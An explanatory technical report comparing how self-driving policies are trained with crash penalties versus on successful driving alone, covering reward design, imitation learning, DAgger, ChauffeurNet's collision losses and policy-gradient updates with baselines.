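# Training self-driving cars with penalties for failure, compared with training on successes only

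## Rewards, penalties and training on successes only

Many recent self-driving systems use a neural network to turn sensor data into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers train the network on a large amount of real or simulated driving, adjusting it until it drives well. Most start with recordings of human drivers, who seldom crash, so nearly all the training examples are successes. Some also let the network fail, usually in a simulator, and penalize each failure by lowering its score.

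### A car waiting to turn

A car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction without traffic lights may complete the turn. It may also wait until time runs out, which holds up the people behind it but hurts nobody. Or it may pull out and hit another vehicle.

Isele, Rahimi and colleagues recreated almost this situation in a traffic simulator for *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In one version, the car could wait, creep forward or go, and once it chose to go, it drove all the way through the intersection.

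The policy is the rule that picks the action, written as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. When the policy is a neural network, training changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on.

A reward is the score that the training program gives after each step, and the return is the sum of those scores over a trip. Isele and colleagues gave 1 for crossing the intersection, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of a fifth of a second. A car that crosses in 5.4 seconds, or 27 steps, has a return of 0.73. A car that has not crossed by the 20-second limit has a return of −1, and one that crashes after 27 steps has a return of −10.27.

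Most training methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, so that the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. An event 27 steps away counts for 76% of its value when γ is 0.99, but only 6% when γ is 0.9. Penalties shrink in the same way, so a low discount factor removes most of the penalty for a crash that is still some seconds away.

Training can be open-loop or closed-loop. In open-loop training, the network proposes an action for each moment in a recording of human driving, and the program compares it with what the human did. The recording then continues unchanged, whatever the network proposed. In closed-loop training, the proposed action moves the car and so affects what the network sees next. A bad decision at a junction can lead to a collision only in closed-loop training. *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from the chip company NVIDIA,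 treats open-loop copying as the dominant way to train driving policies. It treats the mismatch between fixed recordings and real driving, where actions have consequences, as the method's fundamental weakness.

Driving models can do much better on turns when they are tested on recorded scenes than when they have to drive in a simulator. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models. Four of them had scores on a test that uses recorded scenes, where 86 to 95% of their planned turns succeeded. When all six had to drive the turns themselves in simulators, they passed 36% on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

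### Three ways to train on successes

Success-only training raises the probability of successful behaviour and gives failures no mark of their own. It comes in three main forms.

One way to train a self-driving car is to have it copy expert drivers, which researchers call imitation learning. In the simplest variant, behaviour cloning, the program takes pairs of situations and actions from human driving and adjusts its weights to maximise the average of log π(a|s), the log of the probability it gives to the human's action a in situation s. If a human driver waited eight seconds at a junction and then went, training makes waiting more probable in the early scenes and going more probable in the last one. The objective has no term for collisions. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo, points out that a policy trained this way is not explicitly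 taught which responses are risky.

A project can train a policy in closed loop without ever penalising a crash. Lu and colleagues classify learning methods separately by whether they train in closed loop and whether they use rewards. In adversarial imitation, the policy drives in simulation and learns to make its trips resemble the expert's, so training is closed-loop but uses no rewards. Offline reinforcement learning uses rewards but trains on fixed recordings, so it is not closed-loop.

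Another form of training on successes only uses the policy's own trips. Suppose the policy attempts the turn 100 times and completes it 60 times, times out 25 times and crashes 15 times. The program discards the 40 failures and trains the policy on the 60 successes as if an expert had driven them. Then it repeats the process with the improved policy. Crashes and harmless timeouts both affect the next version only by using up attempts. RoaD, a closely related method in driving research, steers the policy's simulated drives toward the path the human took, according to Gao and colleagues.

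The remaining form is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. The policy tries different actions, and training favours those that earn a high return. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) lists a delayed reward at the goal as the basic way to encourage progress. Many published designs add a collision penalty. Without one, a car that crashes and a car that is still waiting when the trip ends both receive 0.

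A single project can use these forms one after another. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage pattern in which the network first gains basic competence through imitation, then a second stage refines it with other signals, such as a teacher's corrections, comparisons between better and worse trips, or rewards. In such a project, the decision about penalties mostly concerns the second stage.

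### What a penalty separates

The goal-only reward scores arriving, staying put and crashing as (1, 0, 0), and a reward with a crash penalty of size C scores them as (1, 0, −C). If a policy arrives with probability p and crashes with probability q, its average return is p under the goal-only reward and p − Cq under the penalised one. Crashes lower the goal-only score only by preventing the car from arriving.

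Results from Isele and colleagues show that the penalty for a crash can change which policy scores higher. In one set of trials, obstacles up to 30 metres long hid part of the road, and the other cars did not brake. A hand-written rule with a creeping manoeuvre got across in 84.1% of trials and timed out in the rest. A learned policy that could also creep got across in 92.8% and crashed in 7.1%. If a success scores 1 and any failure scores 0, the learned policy scores 0.928 and the rule 0.841. If a crash scores −10 instead, the learned policy's score falls to 0.218 and the rule's stays the same. The rule scores higher once the crash penalty, C, exceeds about 1.2.

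| Way of crossing | Arrives | Times out | Crashes | Score under (1, 0, 0) | Score under (1, 0, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Learned policy | 92.8% | 0.1% | 7.1% | 0.928 | 0.218 |

The gap between the scores for a crash and a harmless failure matters here, but the minus sign does not. Adding 10 to each score in (1, 0, −10) gives (11, 10, 0), which contains no negative number and ranks every policy exactly as before. Subtracting 1 from each score in (1, 0, 0) gives (0, −1, −1), which makes both failures negative but still scores them equally. The shift must be the same for every trip, because a bonus added at every step would favour long trips over short ones.

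Balancing a pole on a moving cart, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, can be set up with either rewards or a penalty. In the default version that George Washington University's *Addressing Sparse Rewards* describes, each step earns 1. In the alternative, each step earns 0 until the pole falls, and the fall earns −1. With a discount factor below 1 and no time limit, the two versions rank all policies identically, because one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

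Other terms in a reward can also narrow the gap between the scores for a collision and a harmless failure. A penalty for every second of waiting encourages the car to proceed, but it also lowers the score for a harmless failure. If Isele and colleagues' penalty of 0.01 per step ran without a time limit or discounting, a car that had waited 200 seconds would have lost as much reward as it would in a collision. Abouelazm and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a fixed obstacle, which can end up losing less reward by ramming the obstacle than by continuing to wait.

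In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of fault in published work. They compared a trip that goes well until a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could estimate both returns, seven gave the trip with the crash a higher return. A reward function needs to rank whole trips in the right order, and including a collision term does little to ensure that.

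Even a reward that looks like (1, 0, −C) needs this check. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated drivers with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for each collision or departure from the road. Their cars keep driving after a collision, so a car that hits another vehicle once and still reaches the goal scores 0.25, while a car that stays put scores 0.

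### Penalties and their near relatives

People use "penalty", "negative signal" and "constraint" for four different mechanisms, often without distinguishing them. A training setup may contain any combination of the four.

A negative reward is any reward below zero. Isele and colleagues, for example, deduct 0.01 at each step, on good trips as well as bad ones. In this report, a negative reward counts as a penalty for failure only if it makes a failed trip score lower than one that does not succeed but causes no harm.

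The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than the policy's average in that situation. Many training methods make an action less probable when its advantage is negative, which can happen even if no reward is negative. Suppose a policy arrives 60% of the time, times out 25% of the time and crashes 15% of the time. If arriving earns 1 and the other two outcomes earn 0, the average reward is 0.6. Arriving then has an advantage of 0.4, while timing out and crashing both have −0.6, so training discourages both equally. If crashing earns −10 instead, the average falls to −0.9, which gives crashing an advantage of −9.1 and timing out an advantage of +0.9. The penalty has made timing out better than average, which is reasonable for a policy that crashes 15% of the time.

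Instead of penalising each crash, the designer can set a fixed limit and look for the highest arrival rate among policies that crash, say, at most once in 1,000 turns. Suppose one policy arrives 99% of the time and crashes 1% of the time, while another arrives 80% of the time and crashes 0.05% of the time. With C at 10, their penalised scores are 0.89 and 0.795, so the more dangerous policy scores higher. The limit rules it out, however often it arrives. The closest design in the review by Abouelazm and colleagues puts driving goals in strict order of priority and gives each a threshold, which someone still has to choose by hand.

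The last mechanism is to end the episode, or training trip, when the car fails, so that it loses any reward it could still have earned. The best-known case is *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018), which presented the first use of deep reinforcement learning to drive a real car. The car, a Renault Twizy (a small electric two-seater) with a single forward-facing camera, learned to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road, starting from random weights. The reward was forward speed. When the car left its lane and could not recover, the safety driver took control and the episode ended. There was no explicit penalty for the takeover, so the car lost only the reward it would have earned by driving further.

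The more efficient version of the system, which first compressed the camera image, drove the full 250 metres without intervention after 15 minutes of training over 11 episodes. A car programmed to go straight ahead at constant speed needed 11 interventions over the same distance.

But losing future reward is a weak deterrent in some respects. Kendall and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which makes an endless drive at steady speed worth only ten steps' reward, so the car could never lose more than about ten steps' reward from a takeover. A car that stands still earns nothing, while a car that drives 100 metres before a takeover earns something. Ending the episode therefore made failure worse than driving on, but not worse than staying parked. In the turning example, if arrival earns 1 and a crash merely ends the trip, the scores are still (1, 0, 0).

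Kendall and colleagues noted other limits of their own approach. Takeovers become rarer as the car improves, which leaves less to learn from. A car rewarded for distance driven without intervention might also avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, say that simple rewards of this type had previously worked only where there were no other road users. They made the approach work in simulated traffic with their own reward design, far more training data and larger batches. Completing the route earns 100 points in total, and a collision ends the trip and deducts 1 point. A car that crashes 40% of the way along therefore misses out on the remaining 60 points and loses 1 more. They kept the explicit penalty small so that it would not punish a beginner for setting off. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026)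 also ends the trip after a collision, but its explicit penalty is much larger, at 500 points against a reward of 200 for reaching the goal.

Ending an episode at a crash deters crashing because the car loses the reward it could still have earned. In a second simulator used by Jaeger and colleagues, every trip ran for 15 seconds, even if the car had already finished its route. A car that had finished had no reward left to lose, and so no reason to avoid a crash, so they added a small bonus for every frame the car survived. The same bonus would work at the junction. If the car received 0.005 per step, it would collect 0.5 by waiting out all 100 steps and about 0.14 by crashing at step 27. The crash would then score lower than the wait, without any negative rewards.

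## What a driving model learns from good driving alone

Most driving projects begin with imitation, and some use no other training method. Imitation produces competent driving in ordinary traffic, but its weaknesses appear when the car enters situations that the recorded drivers were not in. Researchers have fixed several of these weaknesses without reinforcement learning.

### Copying the expert

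Behaviour cloning raises the average of log π(a|s) over the expert's recorded actions. Researchers often flip the sign of that average and call the result a loss, which training minimises. The loss for one example is 0.69 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. Some actions are quantities, such as a steering angle or a planned position. If the policy's distribution over these is a bell curve of fixed width centred on one best guess, minimising the loss means minimising the squared distance between that guess and the expert's action.

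Training on good driving alone doesn't require anyone to design a reward function. A human who waits for a gap and then pulls out smoothly has already balanced progress, comfort and courtesy to other drivers, and the recording captures the result. This is an advantage because many of the published reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined scored a crash higher than staying parked.

A model trained only on good driving can drive well. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network at Waymo on recordings equivalent to about 60 days of continuous expert driving. The network planned the car's next ten positions from a top-down picture of the road, the route and the surrounding traffic. In simulation, even the version that only copied the experts did well at following lanes and stopping for stop signs and red lights. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* reports that such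 a model drives smoothly as long as the situation resembles its training data.

### Small errors that grow

A human driver who keeps to the middle of the lane produces few recordings of a car near the kerb. If the policy steers slightly wrong and the car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, it is in a position where the policy was trained on fewer examples, so the next action is more likely to be wrong. That error may take the car even further from anything in the recordings.

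A short calculation gives the worst case. Let a trip last T steps, and let ε be the chance that the policy picks a wrong action in a situation that the expert would have reached. Assume that after its first error the policy never recovers and gets every remaining step wrong. The first error happens at any given step with a probability of at most ε, so the expected number of wrong steps is at most

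ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

The bound grows with the square of the trip's length, like the bound of εT² that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell published in 2010. With five steps a second and one error in 10,000, a 20-second trip has at most 0.5 wrong steps on average, but a 200-second trip can have 50. Real policies often do better because they recover from some of their errors. If every error took at most ten steps to correct, the averages would be about 0.1 and 1, growing only in proportion to the trip's length.

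In 2011 Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The program records the situations the learner gets into while driving. The expert then supplies the right action for each, including those that only the learner's mistakes could have produced. The program adds these examples to the data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. If the expert can correct a mistake within a few steps, the error grows roughly in proportion to trip length.

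DAgger is awkward to use with real cars because a half-trained policy has to drive them. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, also point out that it can need many rounds of training, and that a small network may never match its expert even with more rounds.

The driver-assistance company comma.ai lets the drift happen in simulation. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) trained policies in two simulators built from real driving data. One warps recorded camera images to show the road from the car's new position. The other uses a world model, a network that generates the camera images that would follow from the car's actions. According to the paper's companion post, this work shipped in version 0.10 of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software.

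DAgger corrects drift without penalties, by adding examples of good driving in the situations the model's own driving leads to. Drift alone is therefore a weak argument for penalizing failures.

### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can match the expert's actions by relying on the wrong cues, which researchers call causal confusion. ChauffeurNet's inputs included the car's own recent path. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop at a stop sign has usually begun to slow down already, so the network can predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. When the network itself drives, there is no earlier slowing to signal the stop, so the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other evidence. They ran their final model in 20 simulated scenes with and without the stop sign, and it behaved correctly in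 all of them.

Models trained on recorded driving can still learn shortcuts. The non-profit research lab KE:SAI (2026) describes two in the documentation for *Learning to Drive in a Day*, an open recipe for training driving models that is unrelated to Kendall and colleagues' paper of the same title. In most recorded driving, the car's current speed predicts its future speed well, so a policy can learn to hold its speed and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. A policy that receives points along its intended route can also learn to steer at them, even when one lies off the road.

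Driving models show a similar weakness with obstacles. In a September 2026 talk, summarised in KE:SAI's *Talks*, the lab's head, Andreas Geiger, presented Fail2Drive, a test with 100 paired routes in the CARLA driving simulator. It includes objects and scenarios that the models had never encountered, and leading models did much worse on these. They had memorised how to avoid particular obstacles but ignored new ones.

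More recordings of the same kind do little to fix this, because the misleading cue is just as reliable in them. A crash penalty in closed-loop training could help, since a car that holds its speed behind a braking vehicle would hit it and lose reward. Bansal et al. and KE:SAI both addressed the problem by controlling what the network could see during training.

### Errors in a dangerous direction

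Behaviour cloning gives the same penalty to two plans that are equally far from the expert's, even if only one of them causes a crash. If the expert passes a parked car with half a metre to spare, a path 60 centimetres further out runs through empty road, while a path 60 centimetres further in scrapes the car. Both have a squared error of 0.36 square metres. The same problem arises when the policy chooses between distinct actions. If the expert waited at a junction and the policy gives waiting a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 whether the remaining 0.1 goes to creeping forward or to pulling out in front of a lorry.

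KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) shows that distance from the human path can rank a dangerous plan above a safe one. A car that travels at 9 metres a second where the human travelled at 10 is 4 metres behind after four seconds, but still safely in its lane. A car that keeps pace but drifts 2 metres sideways in that time has half the error, yet it may have left the road.

A perfect copy of a safe driver would make none of these errors, so their direction matters only to the extent that the copy is imperfect, as every real copy is. Cao and colleagues make this argument for racing, where the expert drives close to the car's limits and a small deviation in a fast corner can make the car hit the wall.

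The recordings also contain almost no crashes, so the policy can learn little from them about which direction is dangerous. Waymo's drivers do not deliberately get into near-collisions or climb kerbs to show a network how to recover. Imitation therefore gives a policy plenty of evidence about driving safely in the middle of the road, but very little about how far it can stray before it is in danger.

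### ChauffeurNet's artificial crashes

Bansal and colleagues supplied the missing failures by editing their recordings. They kept the start and end of a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis and turned the car's heading there by up to 60 degrees. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the result. They discarded curves that were too sharp for a car, but kept those that ran into other road users or off the road. They gave each edited example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not tend to swerve.

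They also added new terms to the loss. For each future moment, the network produces a map B(x, y) of how likely the car is to occupy each square of a grid. A second map, Obj(x, y), is 1 wherever another road user is and 0 elsewhere. With W × H squares in the grid, the collision loss is

(1/WH) Σₓ Σᵧ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y).

A plan adds to this loss if it overlaps another vehicle, but not if it stops short of the vehicle or goes round it, so the loss separates a crash from a harmless delay, which the imitation loss cannot do. A similar term measures how much of the car lies off the road. Both terms are formulas applied to the network's own output, so the program can calculate how to change the weights to reduce them. This does not require reinforcement learning, and the car does not have to crash first, even in simulation.

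The new losses depend on the edited paths. On unedited recordings, the network soon learns to plan close to the expert's path, which never touches anything. The collision loss then falls to almost zero, and the network learns nothing more from it.

The researchers built the system in steps and tested each version in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. In one test, a parked car partly blocked the way. In another, the self-driving car approached a bend after starting off-centre and at an angle in its lane.

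| Version | What changed | Parked car | Recovery on a bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Behaviour cloning, with the past path hidden half the time | Crashes about half the time and sometimes gets stuck | Never recovers |
| M1 | Adds edited paths | Crashes about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
| M2 | Adds losses for collisions, leaving the road and other errors | Crashes about half the time | Recovers at lower speeds |
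| M3 | Halves the weight of the imitation loss | Crashes about half the time | Always recovers |
| M4 | Drops the imitation loss from a random half of examples instead | Crashes 10% of the time | Always recovers |

Edited paths on their own taught the car to recover at lower speeds, which fits the idea behind DAgger that a policy needs examples of getting back on course. More surprisingly, M2, which added the penalties, hit the parked vehicle about as often as M1. When an edited example runs into a car, the imitation loss trains the network to follow that path while the collision loss penalises it for doing so.

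Weakening the imitation loss was meant to resolve that conflict, but only M4's way of doing so helped with the parked car. M3 and M4 give imitation the same weight when averaged over many examples, and the experiment does not show why M4 crashed so much less. M4 crashed in two of the 20 variations (10%), and in some variations the car approached too fast to get round the obstacle.

In a third test, with a slower car ahead, M3 did better than M4. In the two most extreme cases, M4 was too aggressive in passing the slow car and grazed the edge of the road. The test also cannot isolate the effect of the collision loss, because M2 introduced it along with several other terms, including one that kept the car to the shape of the intended path and others that trained the network to predict traffic and find the road.

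On fixed recordings, M0 matched human drivers more closely than M4, although M4 drove far better. A team that judged the models only by this measure would have chosen M0.

Waymo used M4 to plan the driving of a Chrysler Pacifica minivan on its private test track, where the minivan followed a curved lane and handled stop signs and turns. Bansal and colleagues judged M4 not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. They expected the largest further gains to come from exploring rare and difficult situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. Four years later, Lu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation at Waymo.

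### A learned penalty for racing

ChauffeurNet's designers could write down what a collision looks like on a map. Cao and colleagues had a racing car in a version of the CARLA simulator that saw the track only through a forward-facing camera, plus readings of its own motion. Their expert was a controller that knew the car's exact position. They trained the camera policy to minimise

‖policy's action − expert's action‖² − λ log p(safe).

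The first term is ordinary imitation. In the second, p(safe) is the estimated probability that the car can still complete its run after taking the action, and λ sets the weight given to danger. The second term is close to zero while the car is safe and grows quickly as p(safe) approaches zero, so an error towards the wall brings a larger penalty than an equal error towards the middle of the track.

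Two helper networks produce the estimate during training, but only the camera policy runs at race time. One helper predicts where an action will take the car, and the other predicts whether that position is safe. The second network needs examples of both outcomes, so the program lets a mixture of the expert and the learner drive, and collects failed runs as well as successful ones. Every position on a successful run counts as safe. Positions on a failed run are harder to label, because the car may have been safe until the last moment. The program discards those that lie among known safe positions and labels the rest unsafe.

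In the camera-only race, the policy trained with the penalty completed 50 laps in a row within 80 rounds of training, while the policy without it never completed more than ten. Both were trained with DAgger, so even the policy without the penalty had received the expert's corrections for situations its own driving led to. These extra examples of good driving were not enough, at least for this network and this amount of training.

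On an easier task, following the track at a metre per second, both methods reached 50 laps, and adding the penalty only meant reaching them sooner. The penalised racer was also slower than its teacher, averaging 5.67 seconds a lap against 4.81. Cao and colleagues observed that it kept a safe distance from the walls, which probably accounts for some of the lost time. Its performance varied a lot during training, and they stopped at a peak, so the 50 laps are better evidence of what the method can achieve than of how reliably it does so.

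Another supervised approach keeps bad plans and teaches the network to recognise them. The model in *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) generates several candidate paths and scores them, and the car follows the one with the best predicted scores. The model learns to score paths by copying an oracle, a program that rates each path for qualities such as safety, comfort and efficiency. It can therefore learn from a dangerous path without anybody driving it.

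### Copying one's own successes

A policy can also learn by imitating its own successful trips. If the new policy fits those trips perfectly, its probability for each action becomes

π_new(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) × P(success | s, a),

where P(success | s, a) is the chance that a trip succeeds after action a in situation s. Actions that often lead to success gain probability, and the others lose it, although no failed trip ever enters the training data.

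The formula treats all failures alike. Suppose that going immediately gets a car across a junction 90% of the time and causes a crash the other 10%, while waiting for a larger gap gets it across 80% of the time and otherwise runs out of time. A policy that starts by choosing each option half the time will go immediately 76% of the time after ten rounds of copying its successes, and 91% after 20. Each round makes the policy more dangerous, even though it learns only from successful trips. A trip that missed another car by a few centimetres would also count as a success.

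When successes are rare, a related method called goal-conditioned supervised learning relabels failures so that it can train on them. If a robot sets out for point B and ends up at C, the program treats the trip as a good demonstration of how to reach C. Every trip can then be used for training, but the robot never learns that its actions were a poor way to reach B.

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025) adds learning from failure. The method still imitates each trip as a route to the place it reached, but it also uses a learned measure of closeness to judge how near the trip came to its original goal. If the trip ended far away, training lowers the estimated chance that the trip's actions lead to that goal.

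One experiment tested the two kinds of feedback, separately and together, on a point that moves around a square with a round obstacle in the middle. The policy got stuck with only positive feedback and improved slowly with only negative feedback. It did best with both, averaged over five runs. Positive examples dominated early training, and negative feedback contributed a growing share as the policy improved.

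The paper shows the results of this ablation, a test that removes one ingredient at a time, only as curves. The closest figures it lists are from its main comparison in the same setting, a square 2 units wide, where the full method finished an average of 0.152 units from the goal and standard relabelling 0.341. These figures give only a rough idea of the gap in the ablation, because standard relabelling started with 200 random trips in the main comparison, while every version in the ablation started with none.

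In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues first trained each policy briefly to move right, whatever its goal. Policies then trained with standard relabelling never lost the habit, because the method counted every rightward trip as a success at going right. Those trained with negative feedback recovered almost fully. Policies also recovered with a method that contrasts states from different trips without explicitly marking failures, so negative feedback is not the only way to correct the habit.

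These experiments reveal less about crashes than the word "negative" might suggest, because the point merely stops moving when it touches the obstacle. Failure therefore means not arriving. The ablation shows the value of learning from such failures, but it does not test whether a crash should count for more than a delay.

### How far imitation goes today

KE:SAI's recipe is a good example of what imitation can do now. Its model has 68 million parameters and uses only a front camera, the car's speed and, optionally, points along the route. It learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data, and training took less than a day on one machine with eight processors. In AlpaSim, a simulator with photorealistic scenes, it scored higher than NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, which learned from 80,000 hours of selected driving, and Alpamayo 1.5.

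The training has three stages. In the first, the network learns to recognise the road and the objects around the car. In the second, it learns to plan by imitating human paths, using the car's speed as well. The third adds the route points but leaves them out of three-quarters of the examples, so that the network cannot simply steer towards them. KE:SAI calls this last stage "posttraining", the term Yang and colleagues use for a stage that may include rewards. None of the stages here uses a reward or a penalty, and the lab describes the training as imitation of human driving only, with no closed-loop fine-tuning.

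With the same weights, the model performed about as well as the best comparable model on each of six benchmarks. The comparison included only models that had also learned purely by imitation and had not been tuned for a particular benchmark, so it does not show how much a further training stage with penalties would add.

Better demonstrations can also reduce mistakes. In CARLA, the expert is often a program with access to the location of everything, including hazards that the learner's sensors cannot detect, so it can brake for reasons that don't appear in the learner's sensor data. Geiger reported in a talk that limiting the expert to what the learner could detect, together with more detailed route information, sharply reduced infractions. TransFuser v6 reached state-of-the-art results this way with no change to the model's design.

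Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues write in *Announcing OpenGigaflow* that planners relying on imitation or hand-written rules are good at regular driving but generalise poorly to new scenarios. They offer an alternative trained by self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among copies of themselves.

*DriveZero* (Wang, 2026) reports state-of-the-art results on three benchmarks for a system that was not trained to imitate human driving. A teacher policy learned to drive by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, where it had information that a real car would lack. The final system, which sees only camera images, learned by imitating the teacher.

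## How a penalty changes the policy's weights

Behaviour cloning raises log π(a|s) for actions a human took. Policy gradient methods do the same for actions the policy itself took, but they multiply each change by a number that is positive if the action turned out well and negative if it turned out badly. A penalty lowers that number.

### The update for one decision

Suppose a car at a junction chooses from a short list of actions. The last layer of the network gives each action a a score h(a), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

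π(a) = e^h(a) / Σ_b e^h(b).

If R(a) is the return that follows action a, the policy's average return is J = Σ_a π(a)R(a). To improve J, the program needs its slope, meaning how much J changes when a score changes slightly. The slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of log π(a), so

slope of J = Σ_a π(a) × R(a) × (slope of log π(a)).

The right-hand side is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the program can estimate it by letting the policy drive, multiplying each return by the slope of log π for the action taken, and averaging the results. Unlike ChauffeurNet's collision loss, this estimate requires no formula linking the network's output to a crash.

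For a softmax policy, log π(a) = h(a) − log Σ_b e^h(b). Its slope with respect to h(b) is 1 − π(b) if b is the action taken, and −π(b) if it is any other action. With learning rate α, and with the advantage A in place of the raw return, taking action a changes every score by

Δh(b) = α × A × (1[b = a] − π(b)),

where 1[b = a] is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the rest. On a longer trip, the program applies the same rule to each decision and adds up the results. The way traffic responds also affects how likely a trip is, but it doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it drops out of the slope.

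### Penalising "go" and rewarding "brake"

In this example, the policy brakes with probability 0.50, coasts with 0.30, goes with 0.15 and swerves with 0.05. The learning rate is 1, which is far larger than real projects use but makes the effects easy to see.

Suppose the car goes, and this action has an advantage of −1. The score for going changes by −1 × (1 − 0.15) = −0.85. The other scores rise by the probabilities of their actions, which are 0.50 for braking, 0.30 for coasting and 0.05 for swerving. The third column below shows the new probabilities, calculated by multiplying each old probability by e to the power of the change in its score, then rescaling so that the four sum to 1. The last two columns show the same calculation for other updates.

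| Action | Before | After penalising "go" | After rewarding "brake" | After penalising "swerve" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coast | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Go | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Swerve | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The penalty removes about two-thirds of the probability of going. Nearly all of that probability moves to braking, which the policy already favoured, and the probability of coasting stays where it was. Rewarding "brake" instead lowers the probability of every other action. Coasting loses the most, although it may be a good choice, and going remains more than twice as likely as it is after the penalty.

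Penalising an action that is already unlikely can also lower the probability of actions that were not penalised. When the car is penalised for swerving, the probability of braking rises by 0.08, but swerving had only 0.05 to lose, so the rest comes from coasting and going. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that the penalised output always loses probability and the most likely of the other outputs always gains it. The less likely the penalised output was, the more the remaining outputs lose. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single words to whole sequences.

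If the policy instead goes with probability 0.50 and brakes with probability 0.15, penalising a swerve raises the probability of going to 0.58 and lowers that of braking to 0.12. Further penalties would correct this, but only after the car had crashed by going.

A penalty makes one action less likely, and what replaces it depends on the probabilities the policy already assigns to other actions. Penalties therefore help most when the policy already gives a good alternative a reasonable probability, as a policy trained on human driving usually does. A policy with random weights has no useful preferences, so it needs training on successes as well as failures.

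### From scores to weights

The scores are outputs of the network, so the program can change them only by changing the weights. It works backwards through the layers to calculate ∂h(b)/∂w, the effect of each weight w on each score, and then changes the weight by

Δw = α × A × Σ_b (1[b = a] − π(b)) × ∂h(b)/∂w.

Behaviour cloning uses the same calculation with A fixed at 1. Making A negative reverses the change to every weight.

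The same weights produce the scores in every situation, so changing the scores at one junction can also change them elsewhere, which the table leaves out. Ren and Sutherland's formula for this spillover includes a factor for how similarly the network treats two inputs. In their demonstration with handwritten digits, training a network to recognise a 4 also made it more likely to read a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike.

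A penalty for pulling out in front of a lorry should make the car less likely to pull out at other junctions that the network treats as similar. This is useful if a bus is approaching, but not if a lorry is parked there. Training on successful turns past parked lorries would then have to raise the probability again, so a policy trained with penalties also needs examples of safe progress.

### Baselines

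Most policy gradient methods subtract a baseline, usually the average return, from each return before they update the weights. The difference is called the advantage. When a success earns 1, a failure earns 0 and the policy succeeds with probability p, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives the advantage as 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. A policy that succeeds 99% of the time gets an advantage of +0.01 for each success and −0.99 for each failure. A sample with an advantage close to zero hardly changes the weights, so some projects discard such samples to save computation.

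Subtracting the average reward can make a successful action less likely. If a smooth turn earns 1, a hesitant one earns 0.7 and the average is 0.9, the hesitant turn has an advantage of −0.2 even though the car arrived. Subtracting the average also gives failures a negative advantage when only arrival is rewarded, although a crash and a timeout still earn the same reward.

Surprisingly, the baseline makes no difference to the average update, as long as it doesn't depend on the action just taken. Subtracting a baseline c removes c × (1[b = a] − π(b)) from the update to each score. Action b is the one taken with probability π(b), so the average of the bracket is π(b) − π(b) = 0. With or without the baseline, the average change in the score of action b is

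α × π(b) × (R(b) − J).

With enough trips per update and small steps, a policy that learns only from its successes would therefore change in the same way as one that is also penalized for its failures. Real training uses a limited number of trips, so it matters whether a baseline, here the average reward, is subtracted from each trip's reward. If a car happens to make a hesitant turn and earns 0.7, an update without a baseline makes hesitation more likely, and so more common in the next batch. Subtracting an average above 0.7 makes hesitation less likely instead.

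Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, compared two baselines on a choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. The baselines made the updates equally noisy, but one was higher by 1. The starting policy chose the worst action 88% of the time and the best less than 1% of the time. With the lower baseline, some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action. With the higher one, which penalizes more actions, all 15 found the best action, though sometimes more slowly.

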